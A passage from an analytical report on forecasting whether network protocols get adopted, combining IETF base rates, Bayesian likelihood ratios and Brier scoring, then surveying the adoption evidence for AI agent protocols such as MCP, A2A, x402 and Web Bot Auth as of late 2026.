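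Thaler and Aboba list five early competitors to IPv4: IPX, AppleTalk, NetBEUI, OSI and DECnet. They judge that all of them offered positive net value, but only IPv4 is still in wide use, a rate of one in six (own calculation). However, IPX and AppleTalk had many users on local networks for years, so they count as failures only if success means staying in wide use. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether to predict that a protocol will reach wide use or that it will stay there.

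A fair count would start from a list made before the outcomes were known. Poslad's 2007 article lists about a dozen bodies and initiatives that were then developing standards for distributed systems, including those behind SOAP, UDDI and FIPA-ACL. A researcher could list every specification these bodies had published by then and check how many came into wide use. The resulting adoption rate would probably be too high, because it would leave out efforts too obscure for Poslad to mention, but it would be much better than one based on a list drawn from memory.

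### What moving to a standards body changed

The three successes all had many users before the IETF standardised them, so an RFC could improve the specification but could not have caused their initial success. CUBIC's first draft appeared in 2014, about nine years after researchers described the method. Huitema reports that its authors gave the draft low priority because several operating systems already included CUBIC, and at one point only one author was actively working on it. The IETF published a revised version as a Proposed Standard in 2023. The robots.txt RFC settled details such as how long a crawler may rely on a saved copy of the file, but obeying the file is still voluntary.

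Standardisation changed SPDY much more. The IETF's HTTP working group used it as the starting point for HTTP/2 but redesigned several parts, including a compression method that attackers could exploit. Google removed SPDY from Chrome in 2016, once HTTP/2 could replace it. A forecast that SPDY's main ideas would spread would have been right, even though the protocol did not remain in use under its own name.

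The W3C approved SOAP version 1.2 in 2003, which gave the protocol a specification that no single company controlled. Developers of public web services still chose simpler methods.

Protocols that lacked users still failed after moving to a new organization. OASIS, a consortium for business software standards, approved the third version of UDDI in February 2005, and less than a year later IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed the public UDDI directory. Google stopped developing Wave in August 2010 and passed the code to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Volunteers maintained it there until Apache retired it in 2018.

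FIPA's members voted unanimously in March 2005 to join the IEEE Computer Society, part of a large engineering association. According to FIPA, the IEEE accepted it as its eleventh standards committee that June. This gave FIPA an established organisation to work in, and by 2007 it had groups on web services, mobile agents and other topics. But Poslad was already asking whether agent standards should join mainstream efforts, which had more resources and were closer to business needs.

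These cases leave open whether moving a protocol to a foundation or standards body affects its adoption. Backers may hand over a protocol because they are losing interest, as Google did with Wave, and it might then have failed anywhere. A company may also hand over a successful protocol to reassure competitors who would otherwise avoid it. Forecasters can partly distinguish these situations by checking whether use was growing before the move and whether the original backers kept paying people to work on the protocol afterwards.

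## How can these rates be combined into a forecast?

A forecast can start from the success rate for documents at the same stage and then move up or down according to the protocol's features. The calculations below are original to this report unless a source is cited.

### Multiplying the stages

The publication rates from Simcoe and Waguespack and the 60% deployment rate from Guérin give these starting points:

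- **Individual draft:** 0.069 × 0.60 = 0.041, or about 4%
- **Working-group draft:** 0.468 × 0.60 = 0.281, or about 28%
- **Published standards-track RFC:** 60%

If the deployment rate is between 50% and 70%, the forecast is 3% to 5% for an individual draft and 23% to 33% for a working-group draft.

Both products are rough because they multiply rates measured on different documents. The publication rates come from drafts written from 2000 to 2003, while the 60% comes from standards-track RFCs of many ages. Simcoe and Waguespack describe individual submissions as leading to RFCs outside the standards track, and nobody has measured how often those RFCs are deployed.

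Many working-group drafts are not meant to become standards either. In Huitema's 2018 sample, at most eight of the 16 working-group RFCs were Proposed Standards. If half is typical, a working-group draft of unknown type has a 14% chance of becoming a widely deployed standard (0.468 × 0.5 × 0.60). For a draft already aimed at the standards track, 28% (0.468 × 0.60) is a better estimate.

The 4% probably leaves out individual drafts that a working group later adopts. If groups adopted one individual draft in ten, this would add 0.1 × 28%, bringing the total to about 7%. Using the 24% ceiling for publication by either route would give 14%.

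### Updating on features

Bayes' rule shows how much a feature should change a forecast. In its odds form, it is:

new odds = old odds × P(feature | success) / P(feature | failure)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of success, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

The 155 labelled RFCs from McQuistin and colleagues include 88 successes and 67 failures, so the starting odds of success are 88/67, or 1.31. Of the successes, 35 add value to other protocols, as do 16 of the failures, so the likelihood ratio for that feature is (35/88) / (16/67) = 1.67. The table gives the ratios for five features, with 95% ranges for sampling error.

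| Feature | Share of successes with it | Share of failures with it | Likelihood ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds value to other protocols | 39.8% | 23.9% | 1.67 | 1.0 to 2.7 |
| End-to-end scope | 40.9% | 29.9% | 1.37 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| New protocol without an incumbent | 37.5% | 26.9% | 1.40 | 0.9 to 2.3 |
| New protocol with an incumbent | 10.2% | 16.4% | 0.62 | 0.3 to 1.4 |
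| Internet-wide scope | 5.7% | 22.4% | 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

For an RFC with all three favourable features, the odds are 1.31 × 1.67 × 1.37 × 1.40, or about 4.2. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 81%. For an RFC with both unfavourable features, the odds are 1.31 × 0.62 × 0.25, or about 0.2, which gives 17%.

An RFC has only one scope and one type, so a forecaster should use at most one scope ratio and one type ratio. A missing feature is also evidence. For example, an RFC that does not add value to other protocols has a ratio of 0.79, which would lower the 17% to 14%.

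### Why the products are overconfident

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the features are independent among successes and among failures. If protocols that add value also tend to have no incumbent, multiplying the two ratios partly counts the same evidence twice and moves the forecast too far from the starting probability.

There are signs of such overlap. None of the three favourable features was among the 19 that McQuistin and colleagues kept in their final model, so they apparently did not improve its predictions once it included the others. Their effects may also be too weak to detect in 155 RFCs.

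A feature's effect can also depend on the kind of protocol, as Nikkhah and colleagues found for backward compatibility. In that case, a single ratio for all RFCs would be wrong for each kind of protocol.

A simple correction is to raise the combined likelihood ratio to a power *s* between 0 and 1. A power of 1 keeps the full update, and a power of 0 ignores the features. With *s* = 0.5, which means taking the square root, the estimates move closer to the 57% starting point:

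| RFC | Combined ratio | Probability with full update | Square root of ratio | Probability after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three favourable features | 3.19 | 81% | 1.78 | 70% |
| Two unfavourable features | 0.16 | 17% | 0.40 | 34% |

The best way to choose *s* would be to test the ratios on other RFCs, which nobody appears to have done. One half is a judgement, but it fits how weakly the features predict success. The model that used only the 2017 study's features had an AUC of 0.62. If a model with that AUC were well calibrated, and its log odds followed one bell curve among successes and another among failures, nearly all its predictions would be between about 34% and 77%. The shrunk estimates are within that range, but the full updates are not.

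The shrunk probabilities can replace the 60% in the stage calculation. A working-group draft aimed at the standards track then has a 33% chance of being published and adopted with the three favourable features (0.468 × 0.70) and a 16% chance with the two unfavourable ones (0.468 × 0.34). That twofold difference is much smaller than the nearly sevenfold difference in publication rates between working-group and individual drafts. However, the ratios come only from published RFCs, so they would miss any effect of these features on publication, for example if working groups tend to reject proposals that need Internet-wide adoption.

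### Choosing a reference class

Starting from a base rate is often called taking the "outside view", while reasoning from the details of the case is the "inside view". The best evidence for the outside view comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training that included the use of comparison classes improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. Forecasts that trained participants said they had based on comparison classes had an average error score of 0.17, compared with 0.49 for the untrained group.

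That difference does not show how much comparison classes helped, because participants may have used them mostly on questions where a good one was available. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, also point out that people's reports of their own reasoning are unreliable. Instead of relying on such reports, they trained software to detect comparison classes in written explanations, and found that the top forecasters used them more. They caution that insight into an unusual case will sometimes lead to a better forecast than a crude comparison class.

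It is unclear how well these results apply to protocols. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the questions were generally about events between a month and a year ahead. Protocol adoption takes much longer, so forecasters get little feedback and unexpected events have more time to change the outcome.

The choice of reference class gives a forecaster room to pick whichever one supports a preferred answer. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster (one of the tournaments' top performers), recommends consulting several classes. For a standards-track RFC that faces an incumbent and needs Internet-wide adoption, three relevant rates are:

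- 60% for all standards-track RFCs
- 45% for new protocols with an incumbent
- 25% for RFCs that need Internet-wide adoption

The simple average of these rates is 43%, while the shrunk update gives 34%. There is no strong reason to prefer either method, so a forecast of about 40% is reasonable. The nine-point gap shows how much the forecast depends on the method. Listing the reference classes before looking up their success rates makes it harder to choose one because it supports a preferred forecast.

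### Setting a deadline

The 60% has no deadline, so a forecast for a particular date needs another factor, F, the share of eventual successes that have happened by then:

P(success by the date) = P(eventual success) × F

Nobody has measured F, the share of eventual successes that happen within a given time, for protocols. If, for example, half of eventual successes happen within five years of publication, an RFC with a 60% chance of eventual success has a 30% chance of succeeding within five years. If it has not succeeded by then, its chance of ever succeeding falls to 0.30/0.70, or 43%. Slow adoption should therefore lower the forecast, but not to zero.

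A draft posted in December 2026 will become an RFC in February 2030 if it takes 1,170 days, the median for 2020. If deployment then takes another five to ten years, we can't judge the result until 2035 to 2040. The 28% for a working-group draft is therefore not its chance of being in wide use by 2030.

Data on recent protocols can still help to estimate a success rate, provided that the calculation allows for their age. Suppose that a researcher follows 100 protocols. Twenty succeed within five years of publication, and another 30 are only five years old. Of the remaining 50, ten succeed in the next five years. Dividing 30 successes by 100 protocols gives 30%, but this treats the 30 younger protocols as failures. A better method calculates the chance of *not* succeeding in each period, using only protocols old enough to have gone through it:

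(1 − 20/100) × (1 − 10/50) = 0.64

The estimated ten-year success rate is therefore 36%. This method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, assumes that newer protocols will succeed at the same rate as older ones.

A forecast question also needs an exact measure and threshold. With a threshold of one-third, HTTP/3 would succeed if measured by its 39.1% share of websites in W3Techs' *Usage of HTTP/3 as site element broken down by markup languages* (2026), but fail if measured by the 17% share of Firefox page loads that Mansfeld and Inden reported.

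The choice of deadline can matter as much. The Internet Society's *IPv6 Capability Reaches 50% in the Asia Pacific Region* (2025) put the share of users who could use IPv6 at about 40% in April 2025, and APNIC put it at 42% a year later. At two percentage points a year, the share would reach 50% in about 2030. This projection is rough, but it suggests that reaching 50% by 2035 is much more likely than reaching it by 2028.

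### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score measures the error in a probability forecast. Chang and colleagues use the original version, which adds the squared errors for every possible outcome. For a yes/no question it is:

Brier score = 2(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability of success, and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). A 60% forecast scores 0.32 if the protocol succeeds and 0.72 if it fails, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.50. Many people leave out the factor of 2, so scores are comparable only if they use the same version of the formula.

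The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and if the true probability is q, a forecast of p adds 2(p − q)² to the expected score. Forecasting 81% when the true chance is 70% adds about 0.024, as does forecasting 70% when the true chance is 81%. Shrinking therefore helps only if the original estimates were too extreme.

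A useful baseline is to ignore the features and always forecast the base rate. Giving all 155 labelled RFCs a 57% chance would score 0.49 on average. If forecasts that use likelihood ratios don't score lower than that on new RFCs, the extra work has not helped.

A forecaster should also check calibration, such as whether about 28% of the protocols given a 28% chance succeed. This takes many forecasts. With 25 protocols, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see a success rate anywhere from 10% to 46%. Narrowing that range to 23% to 33% would take about 310 protocols. Forecasting earlier steps, such as adoption by a working group within a year, would provide feedback much sooner.

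### Two past protocols

IPv6 and QUIC are examples of how to apply the method when a specification becomes an RFC. CircleID's *Technology Adoption in the Internet* (2020) describes IPv6, first specified in December 1995, as mostly a modest refinement of IPv4 with more addresses. IPv6 faced an incumbent, needed Internet-wide adoption and added little value to other protocols. Its odds of adoption are 1.31 × 0.62 × 0.25 × 0.79 = 0.16, which is a probability of 14%, or 32% after shrinking.

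QUIC became an RFC in May 2021. It had to compete with an incumbent, TCP, but it needed support only at the two ends of a connection, and it arguably added value to HTTP. Its odds of adoption are 1.31 × 0.62 × 1.37 × 1.67 = 1.86, which is a probability of 65%, or 61% after shrinking.

The table gives the Brier score for each forecast under both possible verdicts.

| Forecast | Chance of success | Score if judged a success | Score if judged a failure |
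|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, for either protocol | 57% | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| IPv6, full update | 14% | 1.48 | 0.04 |
| IPv6, after shrinking | 32% | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| IPv6, model from *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* | 1.5% | 1.94 | Below 0.01 |
| QUIC, full update | 65% | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| QUIC, after shrinking | 61% | 0.30 | 0.74 |

With a deadline of December 2005, IPv6 was a failure, and both updates are more accurate than the base rate. If its use in 2026 counts as success, both are less accurate than the base rate. Shrinking the update reduces the error if IPv6 counts as a success but makes the forecast somewhat less accurate if it counts as a failure.

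QUIC is widely used, though not for most page loads. If that counts as a success, the features improved the forecast slightly. But they omit the best evidence available in 2021, that QUIC had been in public use for almost eight years. A forecaster who knew this should have given a probability well above 61%, because existing use is a good reason to depart from the outside view after starting with it.

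#### The risk of hindsight

Neither example is a fair test, because anyone classifying these protocols now knows what happened to them. Classifying QUIC as not adding value to other protocols lowers its shrunk estimate from 61% to 52%. Classifying IPv6 as an incompatible extension of IPv4, rather than a new protocol with an incumbent, lowers its estimate from 32% to 22%. Both classifications are defensible, and knowing the outcome could influence the choice. Chang and colleagues cite earlier research in which high cognitive ability was not enough to overcome hindsight bias.

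The likelihood ratios also use information that was not available in 1995, since they come mostly from RFCs published after 2000. A fairer test would calculate the ratios from older RFCs and apply them to newer ones. People who did not know the outcomes would classify the newer RFCs, and others would judge their deployment. This would work best with obscure protocols, because few engineers could classify IPv6 without remembering how long its adoption took.

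## Which AI agent protocols are in use?

As of December 2026, the best-established agent protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data. Developers download its software hundreds of millions of times a month and have listed tens of thousands of servers for it. Many organizations have announced support for Agent2Agent (A2A), which carries messages between agents, and it has a few named deployments, but its backers' announcements include no traffic figures. Protocols for shopping, payment and identity are mostly newer, and the evidence about them is largely launches and listings.

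An AI agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, such as comparing flights and booking one, to reach a goal. Most of today's agent protocols build on ordinary web technology, unlike KQML and FIPA-ACL, the agent languages of the 1990s.

| Job | Protocol | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and data | MCP | Anthropic, November 2024 |
| Messages between agents | A2A | Google, April 2025 |
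| Messages between agents | Agent Communication Protocol | IBM, 2025; merged into A2A that August |
| Messages between agents | Agent Network Protocol | An open-source community, 2024 |
| Messages between agents | AGNTCY, a set of components for connecting agents | Cisco and partners, 2025 |
| Buying and paying | Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe, September 2025 |
| Buying and paying | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, September 2025 |
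| Buying and paying | x402 | Coinbase, May 2025 |
| Buying and paying | Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, Shopify and several retailers, January 2026 |
| Identity and preferences | Web Bot Auth | IETF working group, October 2025 |
| Identity and preferences | AI Preferences | IETF working group, January 2025 |
| Identity and preferences | llms.txt | Jeremy Howard, September 2024 |

People abbreviate both IBM's protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol as "ACP", although the two are unrelated.

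### MCP: tools and data

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI assistant how many orders came in last week. The assistant contains an MCP client, and the shop's database has an MCP server. The client requests a list of the server's tools, each with a description and the inputs it needs. The language model picks a query tool and fills in the inputs. The client sends the call, the server runs the query and returns the result, and the model writes the answer.

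Until July 2026, the client and server first had to exchange an "initialize" message and its reply to agree on the protocol version and tell each other which features they supported. The server could also issue a session number for the client to include in later requests. The version of 28 July 2026 removed both steps. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each request now carries the protocol version and a list of the client's features. A company with many servers can therefore send any request to whichever one is free.

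David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers developed MCP at Anthropic, which released it as open source on 25 November 2024. The project adopted formal rules for proposing changes in July 2025. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation began with contributions from Anthropic, the payments company Block and OpenAI, and later announced 97 new members.

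MCP's supporters include direct competitors. *Donating the Model Context Protocol and Establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Cursor all supported it by the time of the transfer. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists official MCP servers for the 3D program Blender, the video editor DaVinci Resolve Studio and the animation program Cinema 4D. Support in a client doesn't by itself mean that people use MCP, because they usually have to connect the client to a server first.

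#### Downloads

Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. Monthly downloads rose nearly eightfold in a year, from more than 90 million in November 2025. Of the 5 billion downloads since launch, more than 4.5 billion came in the past year.

These numbers count downloads, not people or programs. Automated systems often download a package again each time they test or install a program, so one busy project can produce thousands of downloads. Growth rates are usually more informative than totals because the rate of repeat downloads changes slowly, but AI coding agents also install packages and may have changed that rate quickly.

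The count also leaves out software that does not use the official kits. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect to MCP servers and found that 81.1% used an official kit. Some of the others may use one indirectly, through a larger framework.

Downloads of the servers themselves are much lower and more concentrated. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) found 99.1 million package downloads in 30 days across 24,806 listed servers. Ten servers accounted for 64.4 million of these downloads, or 65% (own calculation). Another 53,334 listings named no package with a readable download count. Many of these are probably remote servers, which people use over the Internet without installing anything, so a missing count does not mean a server is unused.

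#### Servers

The official MCP Registry, a public list to which developers submit their servers, has grown very quickly:

- In August 2026, Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers.
- On 24 October, Wang and colleagues collected 49,562 records.
- On 5 December, AgentMarketIndex showed 78,140 listings, including a handful from another source.

The three counts may define a listing differently, but the growth between the first two appears to be real. Growth from 21,643 to 49,562 would mean that about 56% of the October entries were new. In Wang and colleagues' random sample, a similar share of the entries with a readable history (581 of 991, or 59%) first appeared after late August (own calculations).

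A listed server may not work. To find out how many worked, Wang and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 entries with fixed web addresses and contacted them on 24 October and again on 24 November. They sent each server one request in the old format and one in the new.

| Response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in the old format only | 499 | 400 |
| Answered in both formats | 98 | 123 |
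| Answered in the new format only | 29 | 26 |
| Asked for a login or refused access | 292 | 275 |
| Could not be reached | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

In October, 62.6% of the sample answered an MCP request without a login. Applied to all 31,276 entries from which the sample was drawn, that share implies about 19,600 working servers, plus up to 9,100 that required a login. By November, these estimates had fallen to about 17,200 and 8,600 (own calculations). The estimates count entries, and several entries can lead to the same company's equipment. They also exclude private servers and those that run on a user's own computer.

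Of the 960 servers that Wang and colleagues could reach in October, 85 (9%) were unreachable a month later (own calculation). Some may have had only a temporary fault, since six of the 40 servers that were unreachable in October responded in some way in November.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) found a much higher loss of servers. It searched eleven sources, including package collections and Internet scans, and detected more than 21,000 MCP servers. It confirmed 640 of them as production servers in July 2026, and 41.6% of those disappeared within three days, between two rounds of measurement. Internet scans probably pick up many short-lived test servers that nobody would submit to a registry, which would explain much of the difference.

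A server can also change while keeping its name. Kraishan found that 51.1% of registered servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised, usually without announcing it, and that 4.2% had moved their remote address to a different host. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how many stable services people can rely on.

#### Calls

Counts of tool calls would be the best measure of use, but companies have published only partial figures. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, after more than doubling in a month. It doesn't give the number of calls, and the multiple may be large partly because the January level was low.

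Resend, a service for sending email, exceeded one million MCP calls in a month, or about 23 a minute (own calculation). *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026) reports that tool calls at Neon, a database company, have grown about 14% a week since August. At that rate, they double roughly every five weeks (own calculation).

These figures come from organisations that promote MCP or sell services through it, and companies with disappointing numbers have little reason to publish them. An agent can also make dozens of calls for one request, so calls may grow faster than the number of people using MCP. But the ChatGPT, Resend and Neon figures cover different activity from the download counts, and all the figures point to rapid growth.

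#### Old and new versions

In November, 73% of the public servers that revealed a version answered only in the old format for starting a conversation, down from 80% in October. The share fell partly because old-format servers went offline. Of the 422 old-format servers that revealed a version in both months, 27 (6%) had added the new format by November, and 16 of those were under a single domain.

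An earlier study by Sunkavalli, which Wang and colleagues cite, found the new format on only 3 of 188 servers about four weeks after its release. The share has clearly risen since then, although the two studies used different samples. Wang and colleagues advise clients that want to reach most servers to keep supporting the old format. MCP now has a formal policy for retiring features (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*), but the specification sets no date for ending support for old versions.

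### A2A and other protocols between agents

An MCP server usually offers specific tools, whereas an A2A agent accepts a task and decides how to do it. The agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of its abilities and address. Another agent reads the card and sends a task. The receiving agent may reply immediately, or it may ask for more information or send progress reports during a long job before returning the result.

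Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and agents inside apps. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Celia can hand a long task to an app's agent. Tencent's messaging app WeChat is connecting to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers in the same way, so people can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call.

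Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. The first stable version of A2A, released in March 2026, is not fully compatible with its predecessor. Ghumare warns in *A2A v1.0* (2026) that a change to the message format affects every program that reads A2A messages. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP.

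Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April that more than 150 organisations supported A2A, and the Agentic AI Foundation repeated that figure in August. Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms can run A2A agents. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced software that .NET developers can use to build them.

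None of this shows how many agents exchange A2A messages, or how often. An organisation can join the list of supporters without running an agent, and a cloud platform can offer a feature that few customers use. Token Binding also had support from major companies, but Google left it switched off in Chrome. But outside researchers could easily miss real use of A2A, because much of it probably happens inside companies or between business partners. The Huawei deployment is better evidence than the number of supporters, because it puts A2A into a phone system that ordinary people use.

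AGNTCY, which Cisco started with partners in 2025, includes ways to find agents, identify them and carry their messages. It also belongs to the Linux Foundation, and it complements A2A more than it competes with it. When the Linux Foundation took over A2A, Converge Digest reported that Cisco would integrate A2A into AGNTCY.

The Agent Network Protocol has a more ambitious aim, which is to create an open network without central control. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, a name linked to cryptographic keys that lets other agents check its identity without asking a central company. Agents can then agree on a format for their exchange. The protocol's developers have published specifications and code, but it lacks the support from cloud companies that A2A has.

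### Buying and paying

Four well-known protocols cover different parts of a purchase. The Agentic Commerce Protocol covers checkout. An assistant sends the chosen items to the shop, receives prices and delivery options, and completes the order with a payment token that works only for that purchase. The shop still handles the order and any returns. OpenAI and Stripe launched the protocol alongside a checkout feature in ChatGPT.

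AP2 addresses the narrower question of how a shop or bank can know that a person authorised an agent to pay. The person signs a digital record, called a mandate, of what the agent may buy and on what terms. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Google and PayPal are combining AP2 with A2A, which carries messages between the buyer's agent and the shop's.

The Universal Commerce Protocol covers the whole purchase, from finding a product to getting help afterwards, and can use AP2 for the payment. The Agentic Commerce Protocol also covers checkout, so the two overlap there.

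x402 is for small payments between programs. It takes its name from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of HTTP reserved long ago but which websites have rarely used. An exchange has four steps:

1. An agent requests a page, a piece of data or a calculation.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and the payment methods it accepts.
3. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment, usually in a stablecoin, a digital currency tied to the dollar.
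4. The server has the payment checked and settled, then delivers what the agent requested.

AgentMarketIndex listed 136,559 x402 services and 78,140 MCP servers on 5 December 2026. But each x402 listing is only an offer to sell something, and the index had no payment receipts for any service in its catalogue. Only 127 services appear to be on both lists (own calculation), which means that few of the listed MCP servers advertise x402 payments.

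x402 payments usually settle on public blockchains, so anyone can in principle count them. Even a complete count would need careful interpretation. Sellers can pay themselves to look busy, developers make test payments, and a million payments of a tenth of a cent add up to only $1,000. For the card-based protocols, the companies that process the payments would have to publish the figures.

### Identity and site preferences

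Website owners increasingly want to know which company runs an automated visitor. A program can give any name in its requests, so Web Bot Auth replaces the name with a signature. The operator publishes a cryptographic key at its own web address, and its agent signs each request with the matching secret key. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature proves who operates the agent, but not that the agent will behave well.

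The IETF formed the Web Bot Auth working group on 23 October 2025 (IETF, *WG Action*, 2025). The group's *DRAFT Charter* named two existing individual drafts as starting points. The group planned to send its main specifications to the IESG in April 2026, six months after it formed. That was ambitious, since this stage took nearly two years on average in Huitema's 2018 sample. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, before the standard was finished, and Cloudflare can check such signatures for the websites it protects.

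AI Preferences is instead meant to let publishers state how AI systems may use their content. The working group has two drafts, one that defines terms for different uses and one that explains how to attach a preference to a page or add it to robots.txt. *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2025) dates the group's charter to January 2025.

The group has struggled to agree on terms. By March 2026, it had removed many of the disputed ones, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences Working Group Materials*, but it made little progress between meetings. In a dispute over the word "search", some participants feared that publishers who refused AI training would also disappear from search results. Like robots.txt, even an agreed standard would depend on AI companies choosing to respect it.

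llms.txt is much simpler. It is a plain text file in which a website's owner summarises the site and links to its most useful pages for language models. It gives directions rather than permissions. Owners can add one in minutes without anyone's approval, so counting the files would show how many owners have tried the idea but not whether any AI system reads them. Server logs could show that.

### Ways to find agents

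Agents need to find one another before they can communicate, and there are several newer, competing proposals for how they could do so. Many build on the Domain Name System (DNS). Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes a draft from Verisign, which runs the .com registry, for two new types of DNS record. One would link an agent's name to its address, abilities and keys, and the other would list the names under which an organisation's agents can be found.

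Identity Digital, another large registry company, proposes DNSid, which links an agent to a responsible organisation even if its keys or domain change hands. The domain seller GoDaddy supports another system, the Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation plans to take on, according to Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation details intent to launch Agent Name Service*. Registry companies have a commercial interest in agents that need domain names, so their involvement is weak evidence that developers want these systems.

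Agentic Resource Discovery works more like a search engine. Its *ARD Specification* defines how an AI application can search for agents, MCP servers and other tools that fit a task. WebMCP lets a web page offer tools directly to an agent in the browser. Engineers at Google and Microsoft are developing it through a W3C community group.

### What the standards bodies are doing

The IETF has not so far standardised any of the main protocols for agents' tools or messages. It has two working groups on related questions, Web Bot Auth and AI Preferences, and has held sessions on several other proposals. A new topic usually starts with a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, where participants discuss whether there is enough interest and a clear enough task to form a working group.

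| Proposal | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CATALIST | Coordinate work on communication between agents | Session in March 2026, with no plan to form a group |
| DMSC | Secure collaboration among several agents | Session in July 2026, with no plan to form a group |
| Agentproto | Shared sessions and a framework for agent communication | Session in July 2026; no group formed there |
| DAWN | Finding agents and other services across organisations | Session in July 2026; no group by September |

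Participants at the DAWN session gave enough support for the organisers to keep working towards forming a group. APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026) predicted a proposal at the IETF's November meeting. Participants had been discussing the draft charter since August.

#### The agentproto vote

The agentproto session produced unusually detailed evidence of what participants wanted. Draft minutes from the IETF (2026) record these results from a non-binding show of hands on 23 July:

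| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place for this work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Three-quarters of those who answered yes or no wanted a group with this charter, but a similar majority answered no when asked whether its scope was correct. Many probably expected to revise the charter before the group started. One supporter of the proposal also argued later that a "no" to the scope question might mean only that the scope was incomplete.

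Forty-two people offered to implement the result, and more than three times as many offered to write or review drafts. Forty-two is a substantial number of potential implementers, but they were individuals at a meeting and were not asked whether their employers would put the software into products. The proposal's presenters worked for Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba. Alibaba develops widely used AI models, but none of the presenters worked for Anthropic, which created MCP, or Google, which created A2A.

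The proposed session protocol would track a task's context as the task passes between agents, even if someone interrupts it or switches from text to voice. One participant pointed out that MCP was removing sessions that same month. Another asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already handle context in their own ways, would rebuild their protocols on a new IETF layer. A third warned that passing authorisation between agents was very complicated and that nobody had shown how to do it safely, so the IETF should wait for a working example.

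Supporters replied that developers were building dozens of incompatible systems and that a shared layer would save them from connecting each pair separately. Ted Hardie, a long-standing IETF participant, suggested presenting the work as a way to pass context across organisations, so that it would not look like a replacement for MCP or A2A. The MCP side showed some interest in cooperating, and one MCP developer proposed a change to the charter.

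The organisers had already narrowed their plans. An earlier version, which Raggett described on a W3C mailing list, also included a protocol for agents to carry out tasks together, much as A2A does. The proposal in the July IETF slides covered only sessions and a framework.

#### How many drafts concern agents?

No complete count of IETF drafts about AI agents appears to exist, and partial counts depend on how people search. In July 2026, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* listed 12 related drafts. It finds drafts partly by looking for the group's name in file names, so it includes two versions of one proposal for carrying MCP over a media protocol and would miss any agent draft that nobody had linked to the group. Jiménez analysed 14 drafts for DMSC from the first four months of 2026, and Domain Brief describes eight on naming, finding or identifying agents. If none overlap,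 these total 34 (own calculation), probably well below the true number.

For comparison, the IETF received 3,274 differently named drafts on all subjects in 2025. Nottingham warned in July, in *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, that AI-generated drafts were flooding working groups, so growth in the number of drafts is weaker evidence of demand than it once was. In Jiménez's analysis, DMSC's drafts had the highest typical score for machine-like style, 56%, though their abstract subject may partly explain the score.

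Few drafts written specifically for agents have been adopted by a working group. The general standards they build on are further along. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compared the status of both kinds of document on 16 August 2026. OAuth 2.1, an update to the system that lets one application act for a user in another, was a working-group draft, as were several documents from WIMSE, a group that works on identity for software services. The main draft that combines these standards for AI agents, AI Agent Authentication and Authorization, was still an individual draft after its third revision.

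#### The W3C, the Linux Foundation and NIST

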